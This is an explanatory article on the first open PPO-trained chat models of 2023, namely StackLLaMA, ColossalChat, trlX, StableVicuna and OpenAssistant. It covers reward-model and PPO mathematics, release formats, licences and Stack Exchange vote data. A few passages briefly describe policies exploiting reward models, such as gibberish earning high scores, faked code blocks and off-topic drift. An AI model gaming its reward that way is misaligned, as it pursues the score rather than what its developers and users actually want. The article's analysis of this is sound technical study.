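# StackLLaMA, ColossalChat and trlX: the first open PPO-trained chat models of 2023

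## How PPO-based RLHF works and why open groups tried it in 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to score well on a learned measure of human preference. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In the first half of 2023, several groups that publish their code and models tried to reproduce the full method, mostly on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. These attempts differed from other LLaMA chatbots of that spring by using reinforcement learning, specifically proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017.

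The method starts from a pretrained language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text and is a poor assistant without further training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a later Llama model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw model continues with George W. Bush's name, then goes on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. The classic recipe for this training has three stages.

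### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer in roughly the same manner. The objective is still to predict the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations.

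A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but doesn't show which other answers are bad. The later stages are meant to supply that information. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses and also includes examples of what to avoid.

The reward model is trained on prompts with two or more answers that people have ranked. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers people would prefer. Rankings work better than marks out of ten because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairs of answers per prompt to learn from.

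For each pair, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ are the numbers the reward model gives to the answer people preferred and to the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that a person would pick the first answer. Equal scores mean a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

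This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and rewards from two separately trained reward models are not on a common scale. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. That accuracy is respectable given how much people disagree, but it leaves many errors that optimisation can exploit.

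### PPO and its two restraints

The PPO stage needs the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts without answers (31,000 for InstructGPT), and it produces the finished chat model. The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. In a step called the rollout, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and PPO then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These steps repeat, with the policy writing new answers each time.

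Left alone, this loop would chase whatever the reward model overrates. The usual defence is a second, frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and a penalty for drifting away from it. In short form the total reward is $R = r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In practice the code works with an estimate taken from each answer, as Ziegler and colleagues wrote it in 2019:

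$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that answer. The reference model doesn't generate answers of its own. If the policy now assigns an answer a much higher probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is large and so is the penalty. The logarithm can be negative for a single answer, but its average over answers sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence, which is never negative. InstructGPT's training applied this penalty at every token.

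Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Without it, the policy can start producing gibberish that still earns a high score, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Researchers never settled on how strong the penalty should be. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes Anthropic's early assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

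PPO itself has a different job, which is to turn scores into weight changes without wrecking the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\left(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(a_t)}{p_{\text{rollout}}(a_t)}$$

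For a language model the symbols read as follows:

- $\theta$ is the policy's current weights.
- $t$ is a position in the answer, $s_t$ the prompt plus everything written before that position, and $a_t$ the token the policy chose there.
- $\rho_t$ is a ratio: $p_{\text{now}}$, the probability that the current weights give the token after $s_t$, divided by $p_{\text{rollout}}$, the probability it had there when the policy wrote the answer.
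- $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the token turned out.
- $\epsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2; the clip function cuts the ratio off at 0.8 and 1.2.
- $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at the rollout and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided, so if an update wrongly raises the probability of a token with a negative advantage to 0.15, the unclipped term applies and its full gradient pushes the probability back down.

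Clipping lets PPO take several training steps on each batch of answers before it needs new ones. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1. PPO scored −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. Controlling simulated robots is very different from training chatbots, so these results are only weak evidence for using clipping in language models.

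Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares it with the version that generated the current batch. That version changes with every rollout, so the policy can still move far from its starting point through many small updates. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run.

That leaves the advantage. The reward model scores an answer only once it is complete, so an answer of 200 tokens earns one number, and PPO has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. It does so with a value function, another network that learns alongside the policy. The value function reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. If the outlook improves after a token, that token gets a positive advantage, and if it worsens, a negative one. In symbols, each step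 contributes

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the value function's prediction, $R_t$ the reward that arrives at step $t$ (the KL charge, plus the reward model's score at the last token) and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, which Ziegler and colleagues set to 1, meaning no discount. The advantage is a weighted sum of these terms from the current token onward. Ouyang and colleagues started their value function from the reward model's weights.

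PPO training requires a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function, while SFT needs only one model. Plain PPO had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language benchmarks. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, a variant they named PPO-ptx and used for the final version of InstructGPT.

OpenAI's results suggested that RLHF was worth the trouble. InstructGPT's answers won about 73% of comparisons against the supervised baseline, and contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Anthropic's results were less encouraging for groups with small budgets. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of their smaller models and helped only from about 13 billion parameters up, and that small models were harder to keep stable in training. The smallest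 LLaMA has 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's threshold might not apply to LLaMA, which is a different model family, but success at that size was uncertain.

### What was public by early 2023

By the end of 2022, detailed descriptions of PPO-based RLHF were public. The InstructGPT paper gave the formulas and the size of each dataset. Bai and colleagues had described Anthropic's version and published their helpfulness comparisons, which are part of what became known as the HH (helpful and harmless) data. Ziegler and colleagues had released code in 2019, but the public version worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, less than a fiftieth the size of the smallest LLaMA.

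Newer tools had begun to close that gap. In December 2022 Hugging Face listed three active open libraries for RLHF: its own TRL, CarperAI's trlX and RL4LMs. It said trlX could train models of up to about 33 billion parameters. Data seemed to be the bigger constraint, because Anthropic had released the only large public preference dataset for a general assistant.

Outsiders apparently could not get a chat model that had been through all three stages and came with both weights and training code. HPC-AI Tech made this claim most bluntly in March 2023, when its announcement, published by Synced as *ColossalChat* (2023), said that existing open projects had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. The company's description of its competitors was too broad, because open RLHF was not new. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a guide begun in January 2023, already applied trlX to summarising text. HPC-AI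 Tech itself had released training code in February, which Synced's *Open Source Solution Replicates ChatGPT Training Process* (2023) presented as a complete equivalent of ChatGPT's process. The narrower claim that no finished chat model of this kind was available may well be right, but it rests on the company's word.

### Why LLaMA made the attempt possible

A good pretrained model was the part that open groups could least afford to make. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that training the 65-billion-parameter version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Meta released all the LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers in February 2023.

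LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, the model from which InstructGPT had started, on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. The margins were often small. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, LLaMA-13B scored 79.2 to GPT-3's 78.9, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, it scored lower, with 80.1 to GPT-3's 81.0. It could also run on a single graphics processor. By these measures, a small team could now start from roughly where OpenAI had.

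LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use, and people had to apply to Meta for the weights, which limited how open anything built on the model could be. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the company published only StackLLaMA's adapter weights, the small matrices trained on top of the frozen original, because of the licence. Users had to get the base model from Meta. ColossalChat had another restriction because some of its instruction data derived from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbade using such data to develop competitors.

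Most people who got hold of LLaMA used supervised fine-tuning, which was cheaper than RLHF. On 13 March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples for under $600. In preliminary tests it behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Vicuna, another LLaMA chatbot, also relied on supervised training. Lambert later counted both as ordinary fine-tuning and said the benchmark for such models was "fully vibes", along with some human evaluation. Their success encouraged a belief that instruction tuning was enough and that RLHF might not be needed. Cost also discouraged RLHF, since Lambert puts serious preference-data budgets at $100,000 to $1 million, more than open groups could afford.

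Three projects used PPO anyway. StackLLaMA, which Hugging Face published on 5 April 2023, is a LLaMA model tuned on Stack Exchange questions and answers and then trained with PPO. ColossalChat, which HPC-AI Tech announced in late March, is an English and Chinese chat model built on LLaMA, with code for all three stages. CarperAI's library trlX began as an offshoot of TRL. The paper *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a framework for RLHF on models with 70 billion or more parameters.

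## What each project released and which models PPO trained

Hugging Face released adapter weights for every stage of StackLLaMA's training, while HPC-AI Tech released code, data and a demo for ColossalChat. CarperAI's main release was the trlX library, which its own members and other groups used to train models. These differences matter because publishing PPO code doesn't show that PPO produced a usable model.

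### StackLLaMA

Hugging Face released StackLLaMA as three LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters for LLaMA-7B, each in its own repository: *llama-7b-se-peft* for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), *llama-7b-se-rm-peft* for the reward model and *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* for the model after PPO. The SFT and PPO adapters are 33.6 megabytes each. At four bytes per parameter, each has about 8.4 million trained parameters, or roughly one for every 800 in LLaMA-7B.

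Meta's licence kept Hugging Face from including the base model, so anyone rebuilding StackLLaMA has to start with Meta's weights and convert them to the format of Hugging Face's software. They then have to apply the SFT adapter before the PPO adapter, because Hugging Face merged the SFT adapter into the base model before starting PPO.

PPO almost certainly trained the last of these. The model card *Llama-se-rl-peft* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained with SFT on Stack Exchange data and then with reinforcement learning against a Stack Exchange reward model. The files are consistent with this. A 17.5-kilobyte file stored next to the PPO adapter is probably the output layer of the value function, which predicts rewards during PPO and which SFT does not use. LLaMA-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so such a layer needs about 4,096 weights, or 16.4 kilobytes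 at four bytes each.

Hugging Face uploaded the PPO adapter on 3 April 2023, two days before the announcement, according to the commit history of *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* (2023). On 5 April, the day of the announcement, a staff member with the username yjernite (2023) proposed a *change of license + expanded intended use and limitations*, and a colleague merged it the same day. The adapters now carry the BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence, which permits reuse but forbids a list of harmful uses. Meta's non-commercial terms still apply to the underlying LLaMA weights.

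Hugging Face also released the training scripts, as part of its TRL library, and the Stack Exchange dataset, with separate portions for SFT and reinforcement learning. A demo, *stack-llama*, let people try the model in a browser, but it later failed with a runtime error.

Beeching and colleagues presented StackLLaMA as a demonstration that a language model can learn a target behaviour, here writing answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated highly. They warned that it might copy answers from its training data word for word and that it should not replace human expertise. The model takes a single question and produces a single answer, so it is more a question-answering model than a conversational assistant. Nathan Lambert, who later wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, co-wrote Hugging Face's fuller card for the same adapter.

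Hugging Face's blog post accompanying the release, *StackLlama*, says the demo model was "the result of many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". The settings in the published scripts were therefore selected through a search. They show that PPO can run to completion on LLaMA-7B, but they're weak evidence that it will do so on the first try with different data.

### ColossalChat

HPC-AI Tech announced ColossalChat on 29 March 2023, following the training code it had released in February. As Synced (2023) published the announcement, the company offered:

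- training code for the complete RLHF process, for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters;
- a dataset of 104,000 items in English and Chinese;
- an online demo that required no registration;
- software for running a compressed 7-billion-parameter model on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

HPC-AI Tech called ColossalChat "the most practical open-source project that closely resembles the original ChatGPT technical solution".

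ColossalChat's model is called Coati, short for ColossalAI Talking Intelligence. According to Colossal-AI's README, HPC-AI Tech gave the same name to the software package that does the training. A reference to "Coati 7B" can therefore mean either the finished weights or the code that produces them.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the company could ever download a PPO-trained Coati. The announcement had an item headed "Model weights", but the text under it described "quick reproduction" with a small amount of computing power on a single server, which seems to mean that users would train their own copy. The company's Hugging Face page later featured two Colossal-LLaMA-2 base models and Open-Sora, a video generator, and its recent activity didn't include Coati. This is only weak evidence that the weights were never released, because the company could have taken them down or hosted them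 elsewhere.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave another hint when it announced its own model a month later. It listed ColossalAI among the frameworks for training chatbots, then complained of a lack of open models trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF. It didn't mention Coati's weights, but this is weak evidence because Stability AI was promoting a rival model and also left out StackLLaMA's weights.

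HPC-AI Tech probably published a way to train Coati with PPO and let people talk to a Coati model, but never published PPO-trained weights. Visitors to the demo couldn't tell from the model's answers whether PPO had followed SFT. For judging PPO, ColossalChat therefore counts as a release of code and data, and its model is at best an unconfirmed example of PPO training.

### trlX and its models outside the LLaMA family

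trlX is software, which CarperAI released under the permissive MIT licence. In its README, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, CarperAI describes a framework that can train a model with either a reward function or a dataset that already has rewards attached. The reward function can be anything that returns a number. In the shortest example it counts how often the word "cats" appears in the output of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

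Besides PPO, trlX offers supervised fine-tuning and ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), an offline method that learns from a fixed set of labelled answers. A model trained with trlX may therefore not have been trained with PPO or on human feedback, and each checkpoint has to be checked separately. CarperAI made this easier than most by publishing training logs for its examples, including one on Anthropic's HH data, which the library's documentation lists.

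The oldest relevant checkpoints are a pair of summarisation models. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Reddit posts and their summaries, trained a reward model from the fine-tuned model, and then ran PPO. Hugging Face dates the latest update of the SFT version to 2 January 2023 and that of the PPO version to 12 January. An open PPO-trained language model with downloadable weights therefore existed more than a month before Meta released LLaMA, although it could only summarise.

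The larger set of models appears in *trlX*, the conference paper of December 2023. Its assistants start from four open base models: Pythia at 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX at 20 billion. CarperAI and its collaborators trained several versions of each:

- The SFT version learned from the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data.
- The PPO version started from the SFT version. A GPT-J reward model scored its answers to prompts drawn from a pool of 200,000, some of which text-davinci-003 had written.
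- The ILQL version used reinforcement learning but not PPO. It received a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one.
- A "Vanilla-PPO" version skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to PPO. This worked only at the two largest sizes.

The same paper repeats the summarisation task with a second family of models, which range from 440 million to 20 billion parameters and again have SFT, PPO and ILQL versions. In both families, GPT-J was the reward model, not one of the assistants.

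According to *trlX*, the team released all of these models, but they are not easy to find. CarperAI's Hugging Face account lists 14 models. The nine most recently updated, with updates going back to the start of January 2023, include none of the paper's assistants. Team members may have hosted the weights under other accounts.

### StableVicuna and OpenAssistant's LLaMA models

CarperAI added PPO support for LLaMA to trlX in version 0.6.0, in March 2023. Duy Phung wrote that addition and later trained StableVicuna-13B, the best-known model made with the library. CarperAI created the model's repository on 26 April, according to the history of *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023). Stability AI, which supported the work, announced the model on 28 April.

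StableVicuna went through more supervised training than its name suggests. It started from Vicuna-13B v0, which was already a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B. Stability AI's announcement describes a further round of SFT on three datasets, followed by a reward model and PPO, both trained with trlX. The three datasets were:

- OpenAssistant Conversations, with 161,443 messages, nearly all of them written by volunteers;
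- GPT4All Prompt Generations, with 437,605 prompts and machine-written responses;
- the instruction data behind Alpaca, which text-davinci-003 wrote.

CarperAI's model card, *StableVicuna-13B*, attributes the GPT4All responses to GPT-4, whereas Stability AI attributed them to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stability AI was almost certainly right, since the title of GPT4All's technical report refers to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In either case, StableVicuna learned much of its style from OpenAI's models before PPO began, so it is hard to tell from the finished chatbot what PPO contributed.

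CarperAI's model card lists the PPO settings, including a clip range of 0.2, four passes over each batch of answers and a starting KL coefficient of 0.1, which leaves no real doubt that PPO ran. CarperAI also states that it did not study how the fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour or toxicity.

CarperAI dealt with Meta's licence by publishing a delta, a file of the differences between the finished model's weights and LLaMA's. Users need LLaMA-13B's weights to reconstruct the model from it. The delta's Creative Commons licence excludes commercial use, as The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* also reported. Stability AI offered a demo on Hugging Face.

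OpenAssistant, a volunteer project connected with the German non-profit LAION, took longer to reach PPO on LLaMA. The Decoder reported that a LLaMA-30B model with RLHF was still planned when the project released its first models in April 2023. The history of *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023) shows that this model was uploaded on 8 May. Its name indicates 7,000 training steps, and a successor, RLHF-3, had 5,000.

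These two models used trlX, though the evidence is better for RLHF-3 than for RLHF-2. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project's RLHF models were trained with PPO in trlX, starting from SFT models and using a reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings. Its results include RLHF-3. The project probably used trlX for RLHF-2 as well, but OpenAssistant's card for that model doesn't confirm it. The card covers only how to decode the weights and gives no training data, starting checkpoint or PPO settings.

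The gap is odd because OpenAssistant documented its supervised models well. For a related model called LLaMA 30B SFT 6, it published the whole configuration, including a learning rate of 0.00001 and eight passes over the data. That model never went through PPO, and neither did the project's Falcon-40B models or most of its other well-known releases, so the OpenAssistant name alone doesn't show whether a model had RLHF. The quickest way to tell is by the letters "sft" or "rlhf" in the file name.

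OpenAssistant published its LLaMA models as XOR files, which record whether each bit of the fine-tuned weights differs from the original, so only someone who has the original model can recover the new one. The method is fragile because it requires exact versions of several software packages, and the model card lists checksums for verifying each step.

One OpenAssistant model, *oasst-rl-1-pythia-12b*, avoided all this by starting from Pythia, which has a permissive licence, so nobody needs Meta's permission to use it. Its model card, by the user andreaskoepf, lists the starting SFT checkpoint, the reward model (a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, about a ninth of the policy's size) and the number of steps (2,000), and links to the training log. The model's origins are easier to trace than those of the LLaMA-30B models, but it received far less attention than StableVicuna.

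PPO took up a small part of OpenAssistant's early work. Weights & Biases' *Report (draft)*, which the team last edited on 17 April, lists about 2,000 hours of training: 1,602 for SFT, 321 for reward models and 82 (about 4%) for RLHF. RLHF-2 was uploaded three weeks later, so these figures may leave out much of its training.

### Which release came first

The table lists the main checkpoints in order of date, with the undated ones at the end.

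| Model | Starting model | Date | Training | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarperAI's summariser | GPT-J 6B | January 2023 | SFT, then PPO | Full weights |
| Coati 7B and 13B | LLaMA | 29 March 2023 | SFT; PPO unconfirmed | Code, data, demo; probably no PPO weights |
| StackLLaMA | LLaMA-7B | 5 April 2023 | SFT, then PPO | Adapters (OpenRAIL-M), code, data, demo |
| StableVicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B v0 | 28 April 2023 | SFT twice, then PPO | Delta (non-commercial), demo |
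| OpenAssistant RLHF-2 | LLaMA-30B | 8 May 2023 | SFT, then PPO | XOR file (needs Meta's weights) |
| Assistants in the trlX paper | Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B | Paper of December 2023 | Separate SFT, PPO and ILQL versions | All weights, according to the paper |
| OpenAssistant RLHF-3 | LLaMA-30B | 2023 | SFT, then PPO | Weights on Hugging Face |
| OpenAssistant RL-1 | Pythia-12B | Undated | SFT, then PPO | Full weights (Apache 2.0), training log |

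Several of these groups claimed to be first. Before any of the LLaMA models existed, CarperAI announced a plan with Scale, Humanloop, Hugging Face and others for what it called the first attempt at an open model trained with RLHF. Stability AI later called StableVicuna the "AI World's First Open Source RLHF LLM Chatbot" in the headline of its announcement, but in the text it claimed only that StableVicuna was the first "large-scale" one.

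That headline is accurate only under generous definitions. StackLLaMA had gone through the same three stages and was available more than three weeks earlier. However, StackLLaMA has half as many parameters and answers questions instead of holding conversations. If those differences count, StableVicuna was probably the first open chatbot of its size with PPO training and downloadable weights. "Open source" is harder to defend, because the term usually means that commercial use is allowed, and both CarperAI's licence and Meta's prohibited it. OpenAssistant's Pythia model comes much closer to meeting that definition.

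## Preference data and reward models

None of the three projects paid people to compare answers. Hugging Face used existing votes from Stack Exchange users, and CarperAI reused the judgements that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for the HH data. HPC-AI Tech's code suggests it also used the HH data. Reusing judgements avoided one of the largest costs of RLHF, but each reward model then learned the preferences of people who had judged answers for some other purpose.

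### Turning Stack Exchange votes into pairs

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Hugging Face says in *StackLlama* that it used Stack Exchange data because human feedback is expensive to gather. Every answer already comes with a vote count and a label showing whether the asker accepted it.

The rule for turning votes into scores came from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined it as

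$$\text{score} = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\right) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and gave −1 to any answer with a negative vote count. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, write out the same formula for Hugging Face's version of the data, so StackLLaMA almost certainly used it.

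An unaccepted answer with 30 upvotes scores 5 ($\log_2 31$ is 4.95, rounded to 5), while an accepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 + 1 = 3. The first answer becomes the preferred one, even though the asker chose the second. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one with 7.

Answers with equal scores can't form a pair. Every unaccepted answer with between 22 and 44 upvotes scores 5, so differences within that range have no effect. The rule is much more sensitive at the bottom of the scale, where an answer with one upvote scores 1 and an answer with none scores 0. A single vote can therefore decide which of the two the reward model is trained to score higher.

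Askell and colleagues took one pair from each question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs. Hugging Face allowed up to ten pairs per question. Five answers make ten pairs, so the cap affects only questions with six or more answers. Without it, a question with 30 answers could supply 435 pairs. The resulting dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, has between 10 million and 100 million rows. Hugging Face also converted the web pages' HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks blocks of code with backticks.

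Pairing discards the size of the difference in scores. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 has the same effect on the loss as a pair with scores of 8 and −1, provided the reward model gives both pairs the same gap. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of this information is worth keeping. The Microsoft team trained its own reward models on Stack Exchange votes and required a wider gap in reward where the difference in votes was larger. An answer with ten times as many votes had to lead by 1, and an answer with twice as many by 0.3. This worked best of the margins they tried.

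### What votes measure besides quality

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the popularity of the topic cancels out, but differences in the answers' age do not. An answer posted within an hour of the question has longer to collect votes than one posted a year later, and once it is ahead, readers are more likely to see it and vote for it. Rosset and colleagues describe this "rich get richer" pattern and say that an answer's position and presentation also influence votes. They still consider votes a reasonable guide to usefulness.

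Hugging Face found that answers containing code blocks usually rank above answers without them. On a programming site, code is partly a real sign of quality because askers often need working code, but this sign is also very easy to fake, as StackLLaMA's training later showed. The acceptance label has a different weakness, since it records one person's decision, which may come before a better answer arrives.

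The voters behind StackLLaMA's preference data are not typical of the people who might use a chatbot. *Llama-se-rm-peft*, Hugging Face's model card for the reward model, cites Stack Overflow's 2022 survey. Most respondents identified as White or European, as men, aged 25 to 34 and based in the United States, with a significant share from India.

Votes directly measure the approval of Stack Exchange users, biases included, which is what Hugging Face wanted. They are much less suitable as a measure of good answers in general. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues trained preference models (their term for reward models) on votes and similar public data only as a first step, then trained them further on smaller datasets made for each task. They suspected that the later training had to undo some of the rankings learned in the first step. Replacing the rankings in the first step with simple labels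 of "good" and "bad" raised accuracy on the later tasks by about 5 points on average when only 500 task-specific pairs were available. StackLLaMA had no second step and used the reward model trained on votes for PPO.

### StackLLaMA's reward model

Hugging Face trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs, at most 1% of those in the dataset, and held out another 50,000 for evaluation. Training ran for one epoch in batches of four. The model was LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters of rank 8, half the rank used for supervised fine-tuning. The published code uses the standard pairwise loss with no added terms.

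That choice carries some risk. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only to rank answers tends to learn trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words. They added a second term to the loss that trained the model to reproduce the better answer token by token, and this consistently improved results on later tasks. StackLLaMA's reward model was applied only to Stack Exchange questions, so the problem may have been milder there.

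Neither the model card nor Hugging Face's library documentation gives an accuracy for this reward model. On the public preference datasets of the time, reward models commonly ordered 60% to 70% of pairs correctly. If a reward model scores one answer 0.7 above another, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$. A well-calibrated model that gave every pair this gap would therefore order about 67% of pairs correctly. Its average loss would be 0.64, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so even a useful reward model may barely lower the loss.

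The same 67% could come from a model that always ranks a third of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. During PPO, such a model would steer the policy away from clearly bad answers, but its preference between two decent ones would be random.

Real reward models seem to show roughly this pattern. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the successor to LLaMA, reports that accuracy was highest on pairs where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better. As the answers became more alike, accuracy fell steadily, and so did agreement between annotators. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on how many pairs of similar answers the test contains, so figures from different datasets can't be compared directly.

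Rosset and colleagues independently tested StackLLaMA's reward model. One test used comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. In the other tests, they mixed the real answers to a question with about 40 answers to related questions and measured how well each model ranked them. The ranking scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, where 100 means the right answer always came first.

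| Scoring method | WebGPT pairs, % correct | Stack Exchange ranking | Reddit history ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 56.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| StackLLaMA's reward model (7B) | 56.1 | 26.8 | 9.8 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model (6.7B) | 76.5 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Rosset and colleagues, votes only (220M) | 51.1 | 31.2 | 24.0 |
| Rosset and colleagues, votes plus off-topic answers (220M) | 55.7 | 64.3 | 63.1 |

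StackLLaMA's reward model did no better on WebGPT's pairs than a rule that always picks the longer answer. This doesn't show that Hugging Face trained it badly, since the Microsoft team's small model, also trained only on votes, was close to guessing, and even their best 7-billion-parameter model reached only 61.3%. OpenAssistant scored much higher, but the comparison isn't fair because its training data included WebGPT comparisons. The simplest explanation is that Stack Exchange votes are a poor guide to which answers people prefer elsewhere. StackLLaMA's reward model also ranked history answers worse than length alone did, which fits this explanation.

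The reward model's weak ranking on Stack Exchange itself probably has another cause. Both answers in a training pair were written for the same question, so a reward model can do well in training without learning to recognize whether an answer fits the question. When Rosset and colleagues added popular answers to related questions as bad examples, their small model's score rose from 31.2 to 64.3. StackLLaMA's training data had no such examples, so in principle its policy could have drifted off topic and still earned a good score, though the KL penalty would have discouraged this.

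In *Reinforcement Learning for Question Answering in Programming domain using Public Community Scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) trained the 125-million-parameter GPT Neo on Stack Overflow questions about Python. They built one reward model from pairs of answers, using logarithmic vote scores with a bonus for accepted answers, and another that predicted each answer's normalised rating directly. PPO failed to converge with the first but worked with the second. The two reward models' rankings of the same answers were almost uncorrelated.

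This goes against the usual advice to prefer rankings to ratings, but it is weak evidence about StackLLaMA. GPT Neo is about a fiftieth of LLaMA-7B's size, and the fine-tuning set had only 6,946 entries. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also added machine-written answers to the pairs and always labelled them as worse. A reward model could learn from this to penalise any machine-written text, which would leave a policy little room to raise its reward. Hugging Face's pairs, by contrast, contained only answers posted on Stack Exchange.

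### trlX's reward models and the HH data

CarperAI had data much closer to its purpose. Each item in the HH data is a conversation ending with a user message, followed by two possible assistant replies and a label for the one a person preferred. According to *trlX*, the dataset has 118,000 items in three parts: 42,000 with replies from a prompted language model, 40,000 with replies from the same model after re-ranking, and 22,000 with replies from an early RLHF model. These add up to only 104,000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team trained on the helpfulness comparisons from the first two parts, known together as the static subset.

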